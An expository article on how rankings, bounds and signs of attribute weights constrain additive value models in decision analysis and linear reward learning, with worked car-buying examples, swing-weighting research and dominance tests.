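# Using rankings, bounds and signs of attribute weights in decision analysis and reward learning

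## Weights and what a partial answer says about them

Multiattribute decision analysis is a set of methods for choosing among options that differ in several attributes, such as cars that differ in price, safety and comfort. Its standard model scores each option on each attribute, multiplies each score by a weight and adds up the results. Researchers in reward learning, a younger field within machine learning, try to work out what a robot or a piece of software should aim for from a person's choices, demonstrations or statements. Many of them use the same weighted sum, but call it a reward function and call the attributes features.

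In both fields, people can often say which attributes matter, whether more of each is good or bad, and which matters most, but they find it much harder to give exact weights. Sarabando and Dias (2009), in *Multiattribute Choice With Ordinal Information*, give several reasons: people express value judgments more easily in words than in numbers, the weights they give depend on how the analyst asks the question, and some decision makers either don't want to state precise trade-offs in public or represent a group that has never agreed on any. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, remarked that they could drive competently but could not confidently write down a reward function for driving well.

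A coarse answer still narrows down the possible weights. For example, "A matters more than B" rules out every set of weights in which B's weight is larger. An analyst can then look for choices that are good under all the remaining sets.

### One sum in two fields

For an option *a* and *n* attributes, the additive value model is

V(a) = w₁v₁(a) + w₂v₂(a) + … + wₙvₙ(a) = Σ wᵢvᵢ(a),

where vᵢ(a) is the option's score on attribute *i* and wᵢ is that attribute's weight. Salo and Hämäläinen, in *Preference Programming*, let each score run from 0 to 1 and allow it to be a curved function of the underlying measurement. A saving of one litre of fuel can then count for more in one part of the range than in another.

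The linear reward is R(s) = w·φ(s), where *s* is a state (the situation at one moment), φ(s) is the list of feature values in that state, and the dot stands for the same multiplying and adding. An agent passes through many states, so researchers total the features along the way. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), a simulated robot arm carries a cup of coffee, and the features include the distance to a laptop, the height above the table, the distance to a person and how upright the cup stays. One complete run of the arm, a trajectory ξ, has feature totals φ(ξ) and reward w·φ(ξ). Abbeel and Ng apply the same idea to policies, which are rules for acting. The value of a policy π is w·μ(π), where μ(π) lists the expected total of each feature, with later moments counting for less.

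A car with four scores and a robot's run with four feature totals are therefore the same kind of object, and any result that depends only on the weighted sum applies to both. A decision analyst's score already expresses how good a level is, but a feature is often a raw measurement in metres or seconds, so any nonlinear relation between the measurement and its value has to be built into the feature's definition. Sarabando and Dias note that many scholars favour other ways of combining attributes, but the geometry in the rest of this section depends on the weighted sum.

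### Fixing the scale

Doubling every weight doubles every option's total but doesn't change the order of the options. Only the proportions among the weights matter, so each field needs a convention for their overall size.

Decision analysts require wᵢ ≥ 0 for every attribute and Σwᵢ = 1, so each weight can be read as a share of the total. Reward-learning researchers usually allow negative weights and limit the length of the vector instead. Merker and colleagues require ‖w‖₂ ≤ 1, which means the squares of the weights sum to at most 1 and *w* lies in a ball of radius 1. Abbeel and Ng bound the sum of the absolute values in their theorems, so that no reward exceeds 1 in size, but use the ball when they run their algorithm. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) and *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* (2026) both fix the length at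 exactly 1, which puts *w* on the surface of the ball and removes the spare degree of freedom. Inside the ball the length can vary, and in the usual statistical model of noisy answers, a longer vector describes a person who picks the better option more reliably.

The decision analysts' convention of non-negative weights assumes that the direction of every attribute is already known. Shi and Knox acknowledge that it presupposes larger values are always better, and where that may fail they advise starting from a cube in which each weight runs from −1 to 1. For a decision analyst the assumption is a minor restriction, because the scoring step has already made higher scores better on every attribute. Stillwell and Edwards (1979), in *Rank Weighting in Multiattribute Utility Decision Making*, call this condition easy to ensure, even for an attribute whose best level lies in the middle of its range.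 A robot starts with less information. Closeness to a person is good when it hands over a cup but bad when it carries a knife, so the sign of that weight is unknown until the robot has evidence about it. With four features there are sixteen possible patterns of plus and minus signs, and the non-negative convention allows only one.

Once the person has said that more of a feature is bad, the researcher can replace φⱼ with −φⱼ, which changes the sign of the weight and leaves every total the same. After that, the two conventions differ only in how they measure length.

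*Scale Dependence and Ranking Intervals in Additive Value Models* points out that even that difference can matter when the weights are uncertain, because the relative ranking of options may then depend on the normalisation as well as on the person's preferences. Rescaling doesn't change the fact that Car 3 beats Car 2 under these weights, but it does change the size of the lead, which is 13.6 points here. The result of a rule that compares leads across different weight vectors therefore depends on which convention the analyst happened to choose.

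### Answers as constraints

Most partial answers translate directly into an inequality or an equation. The rows about importance apply when the signs are known and the weights are non-negative. In these rows, "matters more" refers to the change from an attribute's worst level to its best, because a weight means little unless the range of the score it multiplies is known.

| What the person says | Constraint on the weights |
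|---|---|
| More of A1 is better (or worse) | w₁ ≥ 0 (or w₁ ≤ 0) |
| A4 makes no difference | w₄ = 0 |
| A1 matters most | w₁ ≥ wⱼ for every other *j* |
| The order is A1, A2, A3, A4 | w₁ ≥ w₂ ≥ w₃ ≥ w₄ |
| A1 matters more than A2 and more than A3 (nothing on A2 against A3) | w₁ ≥ w₂ and w₁ ≥ w₃ |
| A1 outweighs A2 by at least some margin α | w₁ − w₂ ≥ α |
| A1 deserves between 30% and 50% of the weight | 0.3 ≤ w₁ ≤ 0.5 |
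| A2 counts at least half as much as A1, at most twice as much | 0.5w₁ ≤ w₂ ≤ 2w₁ |
| The gap between A1 and A2 is at least the gap between A3 and A4 | w₁ − w₂ ≥ w₃ − w₄ |
| Option *a* is at least as good as option *b* | Σ wᵢ(vᵢ(a) − vᵢ(b)) ≥ 0 |

The admissible weights are the weight vectors that satisfy every constraint from the person's answers. Each constraint in the table is linear, so the admissible set is convex, meaning that any mixture of two admissible vectors is also admissible.

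The type of answer in the last row is common in reward learning. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, collect such comparisons between imagined outcomes. In their pandemic example, one outcome might combine few critical cases with a long, strict lockdown, and the other more cases with looser rules. When their method assumes the answers contain no errors, they use linear programming, a standard technique for problems with linear constraints, to find a weight vector that fits all of them. They require the preferred outcome to score higher by a small margin. Without a margin or a fixed length for the weight vector, a vector of all zeros would satisfy every comparison without ranking any outcome above another.

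If the signs of the weights are still unknown, "A1 matters more than A2" means only that |w₁| ≥ |w₂|, and the set of weights satisfying this is not convex. For example, (0.6, 0.5) and (−0.6, 0.5) both satisfy it, but their midpoint (0, 0.5) does not. This is a good practical reason to ask about signs before order.

People who say an attribute "makes no difference" may well mean that it makes hardly any. An analyst can relax w₄ = 0 to |w₄| ≤ ε for some small ε, or use a probability distribution concentrated near zero, as Merker and colleagues do.

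Salo and Punkka (2005), in *Rank Inclusion in Criteria Hierarchies*, let people name a group of attributes that contains the most important one. Suppose a buyer who is weighing cost, quality and comfort says that either cost or quality matters most. The weights (0.52, 0, 0.48), listed in that order, fit the answer, and so do (0, 0.52, 0.48). Their midpoint, (0.26, 0.26, 0.48), does not, because comfort has the largest weight. The set of admissible weights is therefore not convex, but it is a union of convex pieces that an analyst can treat one at a time.

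Answers can also contradict one another, leaving no admissible weights. Salo and Hämäläinen describe two remedies. The analyst can ask the person to withdraw or change earlier statements, at the risk of losing the ones they felt surest about. Or the analyst can show the person what their earlier answers imply before asking each new question.

### The triangle and its corners

With three attributes and weights that sum to 1, every possible weight vector is a point on a flat triangle. At the tips, (1,0,0), (0,1,0) and (0,0,1), one attribute has all the weight, and at the centre the weights are equal. Each answer rules out part of the triangle. If A3 is irrelevant, only the side between the first two tips remains. A lower bound on w₁ cuts the triangle parallel to the side opposite the first tip and leaves the part near that tip. A ratio bound such as w₁ ≥ 2w₂ cuts it along a line through the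 third tip. The comparison w₁ ≥ w₂ does too, and its line passes through the centre to the midpoint of the opposite side. Three such lines, one for each pair of attributes, divide the triangle into six smaller triangles of equal size, one for each possible order. "A1 matters most" leaves the two small triangles that touch the first tip. The full order A1, A2, A3 leaves only one, with corners (1,0,0), (1/2,1/2,0) and (1/3,1/3,1/3).

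The same pattern holds for any number of attributes. A full ranking of *n* attributes leaves a region with exactly *n* corners:

(1, 0, …, 0), (1/2, 1/2, 0, …, 0), …, (1/n, 1/n, …, 1/n).

To see why, look at the drops between neighbouring weights. Let dₖ = wₖ − wₖ₊₁, and let the last drop be dₙ = wₙ. The ranking amounts to the statement that no drop is negative. Each weight is the sum of all the drops from its own position onward, so the drop dₖ adds an equal amount to each of the first *k* weights and contributes k·dₖ to their total of 1. Write tₖ = k·dₖ. The numbers t₁, …, tₙ are then non-negative and sum to 1, and

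w = t₁(1, 0, …, 0) + t₂(1/2, 1/2, 0, …, 0) + … + tₙ(1/n, …, 1/n).

Every admissible vector is thus a mixture of the listed vectors, none of which is a mixture of the others. Llamazares (2024), in *Ranking voting systems and surrogate weights*, restates a more general theorem of this kind for elections in which first, second and third places earn different numbers of points. The theorem also covers stronger answers. With w₁ ≥ 2w₂ ≥ 3w₃, for example, the corners become (1,0,0), (2/3,1/3,0) and (6/11,3/11,2/11), and equal weights are no longer admissible. If a ranking also requires the last weight to be at least ε, every attribute first receives ε, and the remaining 1 − nε is divided as before. The equal-weights corner stays where it was, and the others move towards it.

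Corners are useful because an option's total is linear in the weights, so its highest and lowest admissible values always occur at corners. They aren't always this easy to find. *Extreme point-based multi-attribute decision analysis with incomplete information* (Ahn, 2015) gives a simple change of variables that works for many common kinds of answer but not for all. In *Robust decision analysis under severe uncertainty and ambiguous tradeoffs* (2021), a study of an invasive species, the analysts turned one expert's assessments into linear inequalities on four weights. They used standard software to compute the eight corners of the resulting set.

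### Four cars

Stillwell and Edwards give an example small enough to work by hand. They imagined a buyer choosing among eight cars and drew the cars' scores on four unnamed attributes, A1 to A4, at random. Four of the cars can be eliminated immediately because, for each, another car does at least as well on every attribute and better on at least one. The buyer's true weights are (0.4, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1), which agree with the order A1 ≥ A2 ≥ A3 ≥ A4. The remaining four cars compare as follows.

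| | A1 | A2 | A3 | A4 | Total, true weights | Total, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car 2 | 37 | 77 | 99 | 96 | 65.1 | 77.25 |
| Car 3 | 89 | 85 | 28 | 63 | 78.7 | 66.25 |
| Car 7 | 2 | 81 | 29 | 0 | 36.1 | 28 |
| Car 8 | 5 | 91 | 0 | 0 | 38.4 | 24 |

Car 3 is the right choice for this buyer. It leads Car 2 by 52 points on A1 and 8 on A2, the attributes with most of the weight, and trails by 71 on A3 and 33 on A4. Equal weights count all four differences equally, so Car 2 ranks first. A buyer who used them would lose 13.6 of 78.7 points, or 17.3% of the value available. The two columns of totals still have a correlation of 0.90, so a high correlation is weak evidence that equal weights will pick the best car.

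Equal weights were well regarded at the time, and for prediction this was partly justified. The statistician Howard Wainer had argued in 1976 that they lose little accuracy as long as the attributes are all oriented in the same direction and correlate positively with one another. Stillwell and Edwards object that discarding the clearly inferior options tends to eliminate these positive correlations. Every pair of attributes correlates positively across all eight cars, but A2 and A3 correlate at −0.89 across the four that remain, because a car that is weak on one attribute is kept only if it is strong on another.

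They also report an unpublished 1973 simulation by David Seaver with 1,000 options and five attributes, in which the true weights were in the proportions 81, 49, 25, 9 and 1. Totals under equal weights correlated with the true totals at 0.75 across all the options, but at only 0.51 among the 100 options that no other option beat outright. Totals under weights in the proportions 9, 7, 5, 3 and 1, which have the right order but quite wrong sizes, correlated at 0.97 across all the options and 0.96 among those 100. This is only one simulation with one steep set of true weights, but it suggests that the order of the weights alone can give a chooser much of the information they need.

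In the car example, however, the order of the weights doesn't determine which car wins. The buyer's weights are a mixture of two corners of the ranked set, 0.6 times (1/2, 1/2, 0, 0) plus 0.4 times (1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4). The second corner is equal weighting, under which Car 2 wins, and a buyer who states only the order A1, A2, A3, A4 doesn't exclude it.

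## Asking about importance so that the answer constrains the weights

Most people can say whether price or safety matters more in a car. That answer constrains the weights only if it refers to the change in each attribute from its worst level to its best, which decision analysts call the attribute's swing. If those levels change, the weight has to change too, even if the person's tastes stay the same.

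### Halving a price range

Suppose a buyer is comparing cars that cost between $20,000 and $30,000 and have safety ratings from 2 to 5 stars. The buyer would pay exactly $6,000 to go from 2 stars to 5, and value is linear in both price and stars. The price swing is worth $10,000 and the safety swing $6,000, so the weights are 10/16 = 0.625 for price and 0.375 for safety.

Now the cheapest and most expensive cars drop out, leaving prices from $22,500 to $27,500. The safety swing is still worth $6,000, but the price swing is worth only $5,000, so the weights become 0.455 for price and 0.545 for safety. Price now ranks second, although the buyer would accept the same trades as before.

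Keeping the old weights can lead to the wrong purchase. A $27,000 car with 5 stars costs $4,000 more than a $23,000 car with 2 stars, but the extra safety is worth $6,000 to this buyer, who should therefore choose the safer car.

| | $23,000, 2 stars | $27,000, 5 stars |
|---|---|---|
| Original range, original weights | 43.75 | 56.25 |
| Halved range, adjusted weights | 40.9 | 59.1 |
| Halved range, original weights | 56.25 | 43.75 |

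Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt (1978), in *Are Importance Weights Sensitive to the Range of Alternatives in Multiattribute Utility*, derive the general rule. If the range of one attribute changes by a factor T, its new weight is

w₁′ = T·w₁ / (T·w₁ + 1 − w₁),

and the other weights keep their proportions to one another. (If the score is a curved function of the measurement, T is the change in value and not in dollars.) The same rule converts an order. With T = 1/2, the answer "the price swing matters at least as much as the safety swing" becomes w′(price) ≥ ½·w′(safety). An analyst who knows which range an old answer referred to can therefore keep using it after the options change, though here it has become a weaker constraint. If nobody knows the range, there is no inequality to write down.

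### Ranking swings

In 1994 Edwards and Barron proposed SMARTS and SMARTER, two versions of an older method called the Simple Multi-Attribute Rating Technique (SMART). Both put the ranges into the question. Monat (2009), in *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis*, took 42 students and staff at an American university through essentially the same ranking steps:

1. Write down the worst and best level of each attribute among the options. Monat's three cars ranged from $23,100 to $22,900 in price, from 22 to 26 miles per gallon, from 5 to 8 in performance and from 4 to 7 in style.
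2. Describe an imaginary option that is worst on everything. Here it is a $23,100 car that does 22 miles per gallon and scores 5 for performance and 4 for style.
3. Ask which single attribute the person would raise to its best level if they could raise only one. That attribute ranks first.
4. Ask which of the remaining attributes they would raise next, and repeat until all of them have a rank.

The imaginary car scores 0 on every attribute, so its total is 0. Raising attribute *i* alone to 100 brings the total to 100wᵢ. A person who would rather raise style than price has therefore told the analyst that w(style) ≥ w(price), without having to talk about importance. Keeping the earlier improvements in place doesn't change the comparison, because in an additive model they add the same amount to both sides.

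In SMARTS, the person then gives the top swing 100 points and rates the others against it. SMARTER uses only the order, which a formula converts into weights. There is some reason to use only the order. Pöyhönen (1998), in *On Attribute Weighting in Value Trees*, observed that people tend to move in roughly even steps from whatever starting number a method suggests. Someone who starts by giving 10 to the least important of four attributes might answer 10, 20, 40 and 70. If the same person starts by giving 100 to the most important, they might answer 100, 90, 80 and 70. The order is the same, but the top attribute's share of the weight drops from 50% to 29%. Pöyhönen concluded that such numbers often carry little information beyond the order.

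### Direction, irrelevance and bounds

A swing runs from an attribute's worst level to its best, so the analyst first has to establish which direction is better. A simple way is to show two options that differ only in that attribute and ask which is better. It helps to ask this at both ends of the range, because people may want more of something only up to a point. If the two answers conflict, the analyst can redefine the attribute as the distance from the preferred level.

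To test whether an attribute is irrelevant, the analyst can ask whether going from its worst level to its best would ever change the person's choice if everything else were equal. An answer of "no" justifies a weight of zero, but only over that range. A buyer who ignores a $200 difference in price will probably notice one of $10,000.

An analyst can get bounds by asking yes-or-no questions about trades. Over the original price range, a buyer who would pay $3,000 to go from 2 stars to 5 has a safety weight of at least 0.3 times the price weight. If the same buyer would refuse to pay $8,000, the safety weight is at most 0.8 times the price weight. Asking directly for an attribute's share of the total weight is riskier, because the share depends on all the other swings. For this reason, John and Edwards (1978), in *Importance Weight Assessment for Additive, Riskless Preference Functions*, doubted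 that a single number for the top attribute would be valid. They added that if the person does think hard about all the other attributes, the analyst may as well ask for all the weights.

John and Edwards note that ranking procedures usually permit ties. A tie constrains the weights more than "don't know" does. Suppose a person ranks A1 first among three attributes. If they then call A2 and A3 equal, the admissible weights (w₁, w₂, w₃) form a line from (1,0,0) to (1/3,1/3,1/3). If they can't compare A2 with A3, the admissible weights fill the quadrilateral with corners (1,0,0), (1/2,1/2,0), (1/3,1/3,1/3) and (1/2,0,1/2). An analyst therefore shouldn't record "don't know" as a tie, because that would discard weights the person never ruled out. "About the same" is weaker than a tie but stronger than "don't know", and an analyst can reasonably record it as a band such as 0.8 ≤ w₂/w₃ ≤ 1.25.

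### Whether people take ranges into account

All of this assumes that people pay attention to the ranges. In Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt's first experiment, 20 students weighted six attributes of apartments and six attributes of sites for a liquefied natural gas plant. They weighted them again after the researchers widened or narrowed one range in each problem. The instructions told them to consider ranges. Of the 40 new weights, 19 moved in the right direction and one was correct. The required changes were mostly small, so noise may explain part of this result.

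Noise poorly explains the results of their second experiment. The researchers described three cars by mileage and weight, and said that mileage had two thirds of the importance. Then they doubled every car's mileage, which should have raised mileage's share of the importance to four fifths. Of 34 students, 24 said the shares should stay the same and five gave exactly the right answer. The researchers told another group that the numbers had to change, and two thirds of that group's usable answers were in the wrong direction, though the researchers suspected that their wording had confused people.

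Von Nitzsch and Weber (1993), in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, again found that people adjusted an attribute's weight too little when its range changed. Their range sensitivity index is the actual change in the odds of the weight, w/(1 − w), divided by the correct change. It is 0 for someone who ignores the range and 1 for someone who adjusts fully. Monat's literature review gives their results as 0.17 to 0.75, with a mean of 0.34.

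The wording of the question makes a large difference. *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (Fischer, 1995) compared three methods in two experiments. *Measuring value tradeoffs* (Baron, 2000) describes the kind of question involved, in which people weighed a starting salary of $25,000 to $35,000 against a range of either 10 to 20 or 5 to 25 vacation days. Doubling the range of days should double the weight of vacation relative to salary. When people rated importance directly, they hardly adjusted, and Monat puts the index of range sensitivity at 0.12. The index was 0.62 for swing weights and between 0.63 and 0.78 for trade-offs, where people changed a level on one attribute until the two differences mattered equally. A later experiment with four methods, *An investigation of the range sensitivity of attribute weight*, also found swing and trade-off weights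 significantly more sensitive to range than direct ratios.

Even an index of 0.62 may be too low to get the order right. In the example of the halved price range, the correct odds for price fall from 1.67 to 0.83, but price drops below safety only if the buyer's odds fall below 1, which requires an index above 0.8. At 0.62, the buyer would still give price a weight of 0.53 and rank it first. These indexes come from numerical weights, so they are only indirect evidence about rankings, but they are a reason not to accept a swing ranking without checking it.

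Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt suggest that people think of importance as a stable property of an attribute, with some plausible range already in mind. An engineer choosing among bridges that all far exceed the safety standard would still call safety vital, even though the differences in safety hardly matter to the choice. The researchers' simplest remedy is to drop the word "importance" and ask only about changes from one level of an attribute to another.

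Monat prefers to keep asking about importance and change the scales. The 42 participants each named a terrible and an excellent price for a family car, on average about $31,000 and $18,000, and Monat scored the cars on this wider "global" scale. Participants also rated the importance of each attribute after Monat told them to disregard the data on the cars. The Accord cost $23,100, the Saturn $23,000 and the Cavalier $22,900, and the Accord was better than the others on everything except price. With global scales, the Accord ranked first and the Saturn ranked above the Cavalier under all 42 people's weights. With swing weights, the Accord ranked first for 41 people, but the Cavalier ranked above the Saturn for six. In a similar experiment with televisions, 23% of the swing-weight results had the supposedly wrong order for second and third place, compared with none with global scales. A third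 experiment, with guitars, showed almost no difference.

The car data contain a clear sign of range neglect. The median swing weight for the $200 price difference was 0.33 where the two methods disagreed, compared with 0.11 where they agreed. But Monat deliberately chose options with nearly equal prices, and which order was correct was partly a matter of opinion. The Saturn offered one more mile per gallon and one more point of style for $100, and a buyer who doesn't care about style could reasonably turn it down.

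It is also unclear what range people have in mind when they rate importance in general. Von Nitzsch and Weber found that weights based on an "intuitive range" were no better than others. Monat replies that they never asked people for the ends of that range. An analyst can avoid the dispute by stating a wide range, asking for a swing ranking over it and then converting the answer, but the result may be weak. If price outranks style over $18,000 to $31,000 and the full 0-to-10 style scale, then for Monat's three cars the price weight is at least about 5% of the style weight, which excludes very little.

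The harm from range neglect depends on the options. In Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt's first experiment, the students' revised weights gave a different best option than the correct weights did in only 3 of 40 cases. The danger is greatest when the options barely differ on an attribute that people care about a lot.

### Splitting an attribute

The way an analyst divides up the attributes also affects the answers. Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988), in *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, had people weight the same three objectives, described by three, four, five or six attributes. The objectives described in more detail received significantly more weight under several methods. The researchers suggest that spelling something out makes it easier to notice and recall. Jacobi and Hobbs (2007), in *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting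 Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases*, propose instead that people start by weighting every listed attribute equally and then adjust too little. An objective described by four of six attributes would then start with two thirds of the weight.

Averages can make the effect look more uniform than it is. In one data set that Pöyhönen shows, people gave an objective about half of the weight on average when they compared it whole with one other objective, and 0.64 when they weighted its four parts alongside the other's two. One participant included in those averages gave it almost the same weight both times, 0.77 and 0.79. In *Behavioral and procedural consequences of structural variation in value trees*, Pöyhönen, Vrolijk and Hämäläinen (2001) found that splitting an attribute can raise or lower its weight, and can change its rank.

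Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1998), in *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees*, also warn that weights built from ranks can easily become biased. This can happen even when the person makes no mistake. Suppose the true weights are 0.6 for comfort and 0.4 for cost. The person ranks comfort first, which puts its weight anywhere from 0.5 to 1. If comfort is then split into seats and noise, each with a true weight of 0.3, cost ranks first and seats and noise tie for second. If the analyst records only that neither outweighs cost, the total for comfort can be anywhere from 0 to 2/3. Both ranges contain the true value of 0.6, but a formula that picks a point near the middle will give comfort much less weight after the split. The analyst can do better by keeping both answers, which together confine comfort's weight to between 0.5 and 2/3.

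There is some evidence of related distortions outside the laboratory. Marttunen, Belton and Lienert (2018), in *Are objectives hierarchy related biases observed in practice?*, analysed 61 environmental and energy applications. Most weighted broad objectives first and then divided each objective's weight among its parts. The results suggest that each part tends to get more weight when an objective has few parts than when it has many. Telling people about the problem may not be enough to prevent it. Hämäläinen and Alaja (2008), in *The threat of weighting biases in environmental decision analysis*, tried instruction and training with residents and students in a real case about regulating a lake and river system. According to Marttunen and colleagues, the splitting bias appeared even though participants were instructed to avoid it, and some of the students treated the task as a calculation exercise.

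### Reward features

The same difficulties arise for reward features, and raw units make them worse. If a researcher records a robot's distance from a laptop in centimetres instead of metres, every feature value becomes 100 times larger and the weight that gives the same reward becomes 100 times smaller. A statement such as "laptop distance matters more than cup angle" therefore can't be a comparison of those raw weights. Rescaling each feature to run from 0 to 1 helps, provided that 0 and 1 are the worst and best values the robot can reach. For whole trajectories, the relevant range is the range of each feature's total, because a feature may vary a lot from moment to moment and still have nearly the same total on every possible route.

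Features that vary together are harder to rank. If a laptop always sits right in front of a person, a robot that moves away from one also moves away from the other. If the two distances were identical, the reward would depend only on the sum of their weights. The pairs (0.6, 0), (0.3, 0.3) and (0.9, −0.3) would then produce the same choices, so the researcher couldn't tell from those choices which feature matters to the person. A swing question can separate the two features, because the person can imagine the laptop somewhere else. Listing two near-copies of one feature also makes the splitting bias more likely.

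Context can change a swing while the units and the range stay fixed. Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025), in *Context Matters*, give the example of a robot whose distance from a stove matters a great deal when the stove is hot but makes no practical difference when it is off. The person's preference for safety over speed is the same in both cases. The researchers therefore keep the reward weights fixed and learn a "calibrated" version of each feature, which takes the feature's value and the state of the world and returns a new value between 0 and 1. With the stove off, every distance should map to the same value, so the swing is zero and the distance has no effect whatever its weight.

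To train a calibrated feature, they show a person two situations and ask in which one the robot better respects that feature. The person can also answer "equivalent", and the robot learns from this answer where the feature stops mattering. They tested the method on three simulated tasks in which a robot arm carried a block, a cup or a utensil. After the same number of training questions, the method needed about a tenth as many preference questions as the baselines to reach the same accuracy. In a study with 12 people, participants rated the calibrated features as closer to their own preferences than the originals, and the ratings levelled off between 50 and 100 questions. Six participants agreed broadly on how a utensil's sharpness should affect its distance from a person, while the other six described five variations.

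The learned features didn't always become flat when they should have, for instance when the stove was off. Someone who only wants a ranking may find it simpler to name the context in the question, such as a hot stove and a full cup, and use the answer only in that context.

### Catching bad answers

A useful check is to repeat a swing question over different ranges. The buyer in the price and safety example should put price first when $10,000 is at stake, and safety first when $5,000 is. Someone who still puts price first at $500 either cares very little about safety or is answering a question about price in general. If the order changes, the switching point gives the ratio of the weights. This buyer switches at $6,000, so over the original $10,000 range the safety weight is exactly 0.6 times the price weight.

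The analyst can also check a ranking by asking about a concrete purchase. Ranking the $10,000 price swing above the safety swing implies that the buyer wouldn't pay $10,000 to go from 2 stars to 5. If they say they would, one of the answers is wrong. The purchase should resemble the real decision, because people tend to judge savings as a proportion of the price. In one of Baron's experiments, 53 people said how much money they would trade for travel time when buying a CD player or a television costing three times as much. The implied value of an hour was roughly twice as high for the television.

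Numerical answers can be checked for consistency by multiplying them. If swing B is half as large as A, and C is 40% of B, then C should be 20% of A. Baron gave 58 people comparisons of this kind between health conditions. At first, their direct judgments typically differed from the product by a factor of about 2.2. The factor fell to 1.6 when they answered the three related questions together, and to 1.4 when they also saw a suggested set of consistent answers, which they were free to reject. The answers became more consistent but may not have become more accurate, since some people may simply have copied the suggestion.

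Finally, a computer can test whether any weights satisfy all the answers. Suppose a person ranks price, safety and comfort in that order and also says that comfort deserves at least 40% of the weight. Then each weight must be at least 0.4, and they can't sum to 1. A test that allows ties can miss circular answers. If price is at least as important as safety, safety as comfort, and comfort as price, equal weights satisfy all three statements. A better test requires every stated preference to hold by some margin and finds the largest margin possible. A positive margin means that the answers are compatible, zero means that some of them hold only as ties, and a negative margin means that they conflict. The analyst can then remove answers one at a time to find the source of the conflict, or use a probability model that treats some answers as possible mistakes. A complete ranking always passes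 this test, even if the person ignored the ranges, so the test can only reveal that mistake if the analyst has also asked about some trades or bounds.

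## Comparing options under every weight the answers allow

Many weight vectors usually fit a person's answers, even when those answers are consistent. Some comparisons between options come out the same way under all of these vectors. If one car scores worse than another under all of them, a buyer can drop it without specifying the weights more precisely.

Salo and Hämäläinen trace the practical argument for this approach partly to Weber (1987), *Decision making with incomplete information*, which is that complete information can be expensive to collect, so it makes sense to find out what the available information supports. Hazen (1986), in *Partial Information, Dominance, and Potential Optimality in Multiattribute Utility Theory*, asked two questions that need different tests: whether partial answers imply that one option is better than another, and whether a particular option could still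 be the best.

### Testing for dominance

Option *a* dominates option *b* if it scores at least as well under every admissible weight vector and better under at least one. There are usually infinitely many vectors to check, but one calculation covers them all. The lead of *a* over *b* is

V(a) − V(b) = w·(v(a) − v(b)) = Σ wᵢ(vᵢ(a) − vᵢ(b)).

The scores are fixed, so the lead is a linear function of the weights. The analyst uses linear programming to find the admissible weights that minimise it. If this smallest lead is positive, *a* dominates *b*. If it is negative, *b* wins under those weights. If it is zero, *a* never loses, and the analyst maximises the lead to check whether *a* wins under any admissible weights.

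A list of 100 options has 9,900 ordered pairs, and each needs a small program of this kind, which a computer can solve easily. *Dominance and potential optimality in multiple criteria decision analysis with imprecise information* (1997) gives conditions for checking both properties under any linear constraints on the weights. Dominance depends only on the sign of the lead, so for a robot's trajectories the researcher can replace the ball of possible weights with a cube, which has linear constraints. The cube contains the all-zero vector, so the smallest lead can't be above zero. If it is exactly zero, the trajectory scores at least as high as the other under every allowed set of weights.

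A comparison of two options should use the same weights for both. The table shows the four cars' totals at each corner of the set of weights that the ranking A1 ≥ A2 ≥ A3 ≥ A4 allows.

| | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (1/2, 1/2, 0, 0) | (1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0) | (1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car 2 | 37 | 57 | 71 | 77.25 |
| Car 3 | 89 | 87 | 67.3 | 66.25 |
| Car 7 | 2 | 41.5 | 37.3 | 28 |
| Car 8 | 5 | 48 | 32 | 24 |

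Car 2 dominates Car 8 because it leads by at least 9 points in every column. An analyst who looked only at the ranges of their totals would miss this, because the ranges overlap. Car 2's total can be as low as 37 and Car 8's as high as 48, but these totals occur under different weights. Car 2 has its lowest total when A1 has all the weight, and Car 8 has its highest when A1 and A2 share it.

### The running-total rule

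A full ranking makes the test easy to do by hand. Let Dₖ be the sum of the differences vᵢ(a) − vᵢ(b) over the *k* top-ranked attributes. At the corner where those attributes each have weight 1/k, the lead of *a* over *b* is Dₖ/k. Every admissible weight vector is a weighted average of the corners, so its lead is the same weighted average of the leads at the corners. Therefore *a* dominates *b* exactly when none of the running totals D₁, …, Dₙ is negative and at least one is positive.

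*Cumulative Dominance and Heuristic Performance in Binary Multi-Attribute Choice* (Baucells Alibés, Carrasco López and Hogarth, 2006) calls this cumulative dominance and credits the result to Kirkwood and Sarin. In *Ranking with Partial Information* (1985), Kirkwood and Sarin derived conditions for ranking a pair of options and an algorithm that combines the pairwise results into a partial order. They used it to compare materials for containing nuclear waste.

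For the cars, the calculation looks like this:

| | Differences on A1, A2, A3, A4 | Running totals |
|---|---|---|
| Car 3 minus Car 7 | 87, 4, −1, 63 | 87, 91, 90, 153 |
| Car 3 minus Car 8 | 84, −6, 28, 63 | 84, 78, 106, 169 |
| Car 3 minus Car 2 | 52, 8, −71, −33 | 52, 60, −11, −44 |

Before the buyer ranks the attributes, Car 3 dominates neither Car 7 nor Car 8, because it trails Car 7 by one point on A3 and Car 8 by six on A2. With the ranking, Car 3 dominates both, because its lead on A1 is large and each point of that lead counts at least as much as a point lost on a lower-ranked attribute. The ranking doesn't decide between Cars 2 and 3, because the running totals of their score differences start positive and end negative.

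Cumulative dominance is much more common than ordinary dominance when there are many attributes. Baucells Alibés and colleagues calculated the probability that one option dominates all the others when each attribute is either present or absent. As the number of attributes rose to ten, the probability of ordinary dominance fell quickly, but the probability of cumulative dominance did not. Cumulative dominance was almost certain when good attributes tended strongly enough to occur together. Because the attributes were binary and their values were randomly generated, these results don't show how often a ranking will settle a choice among options with continuous scores.

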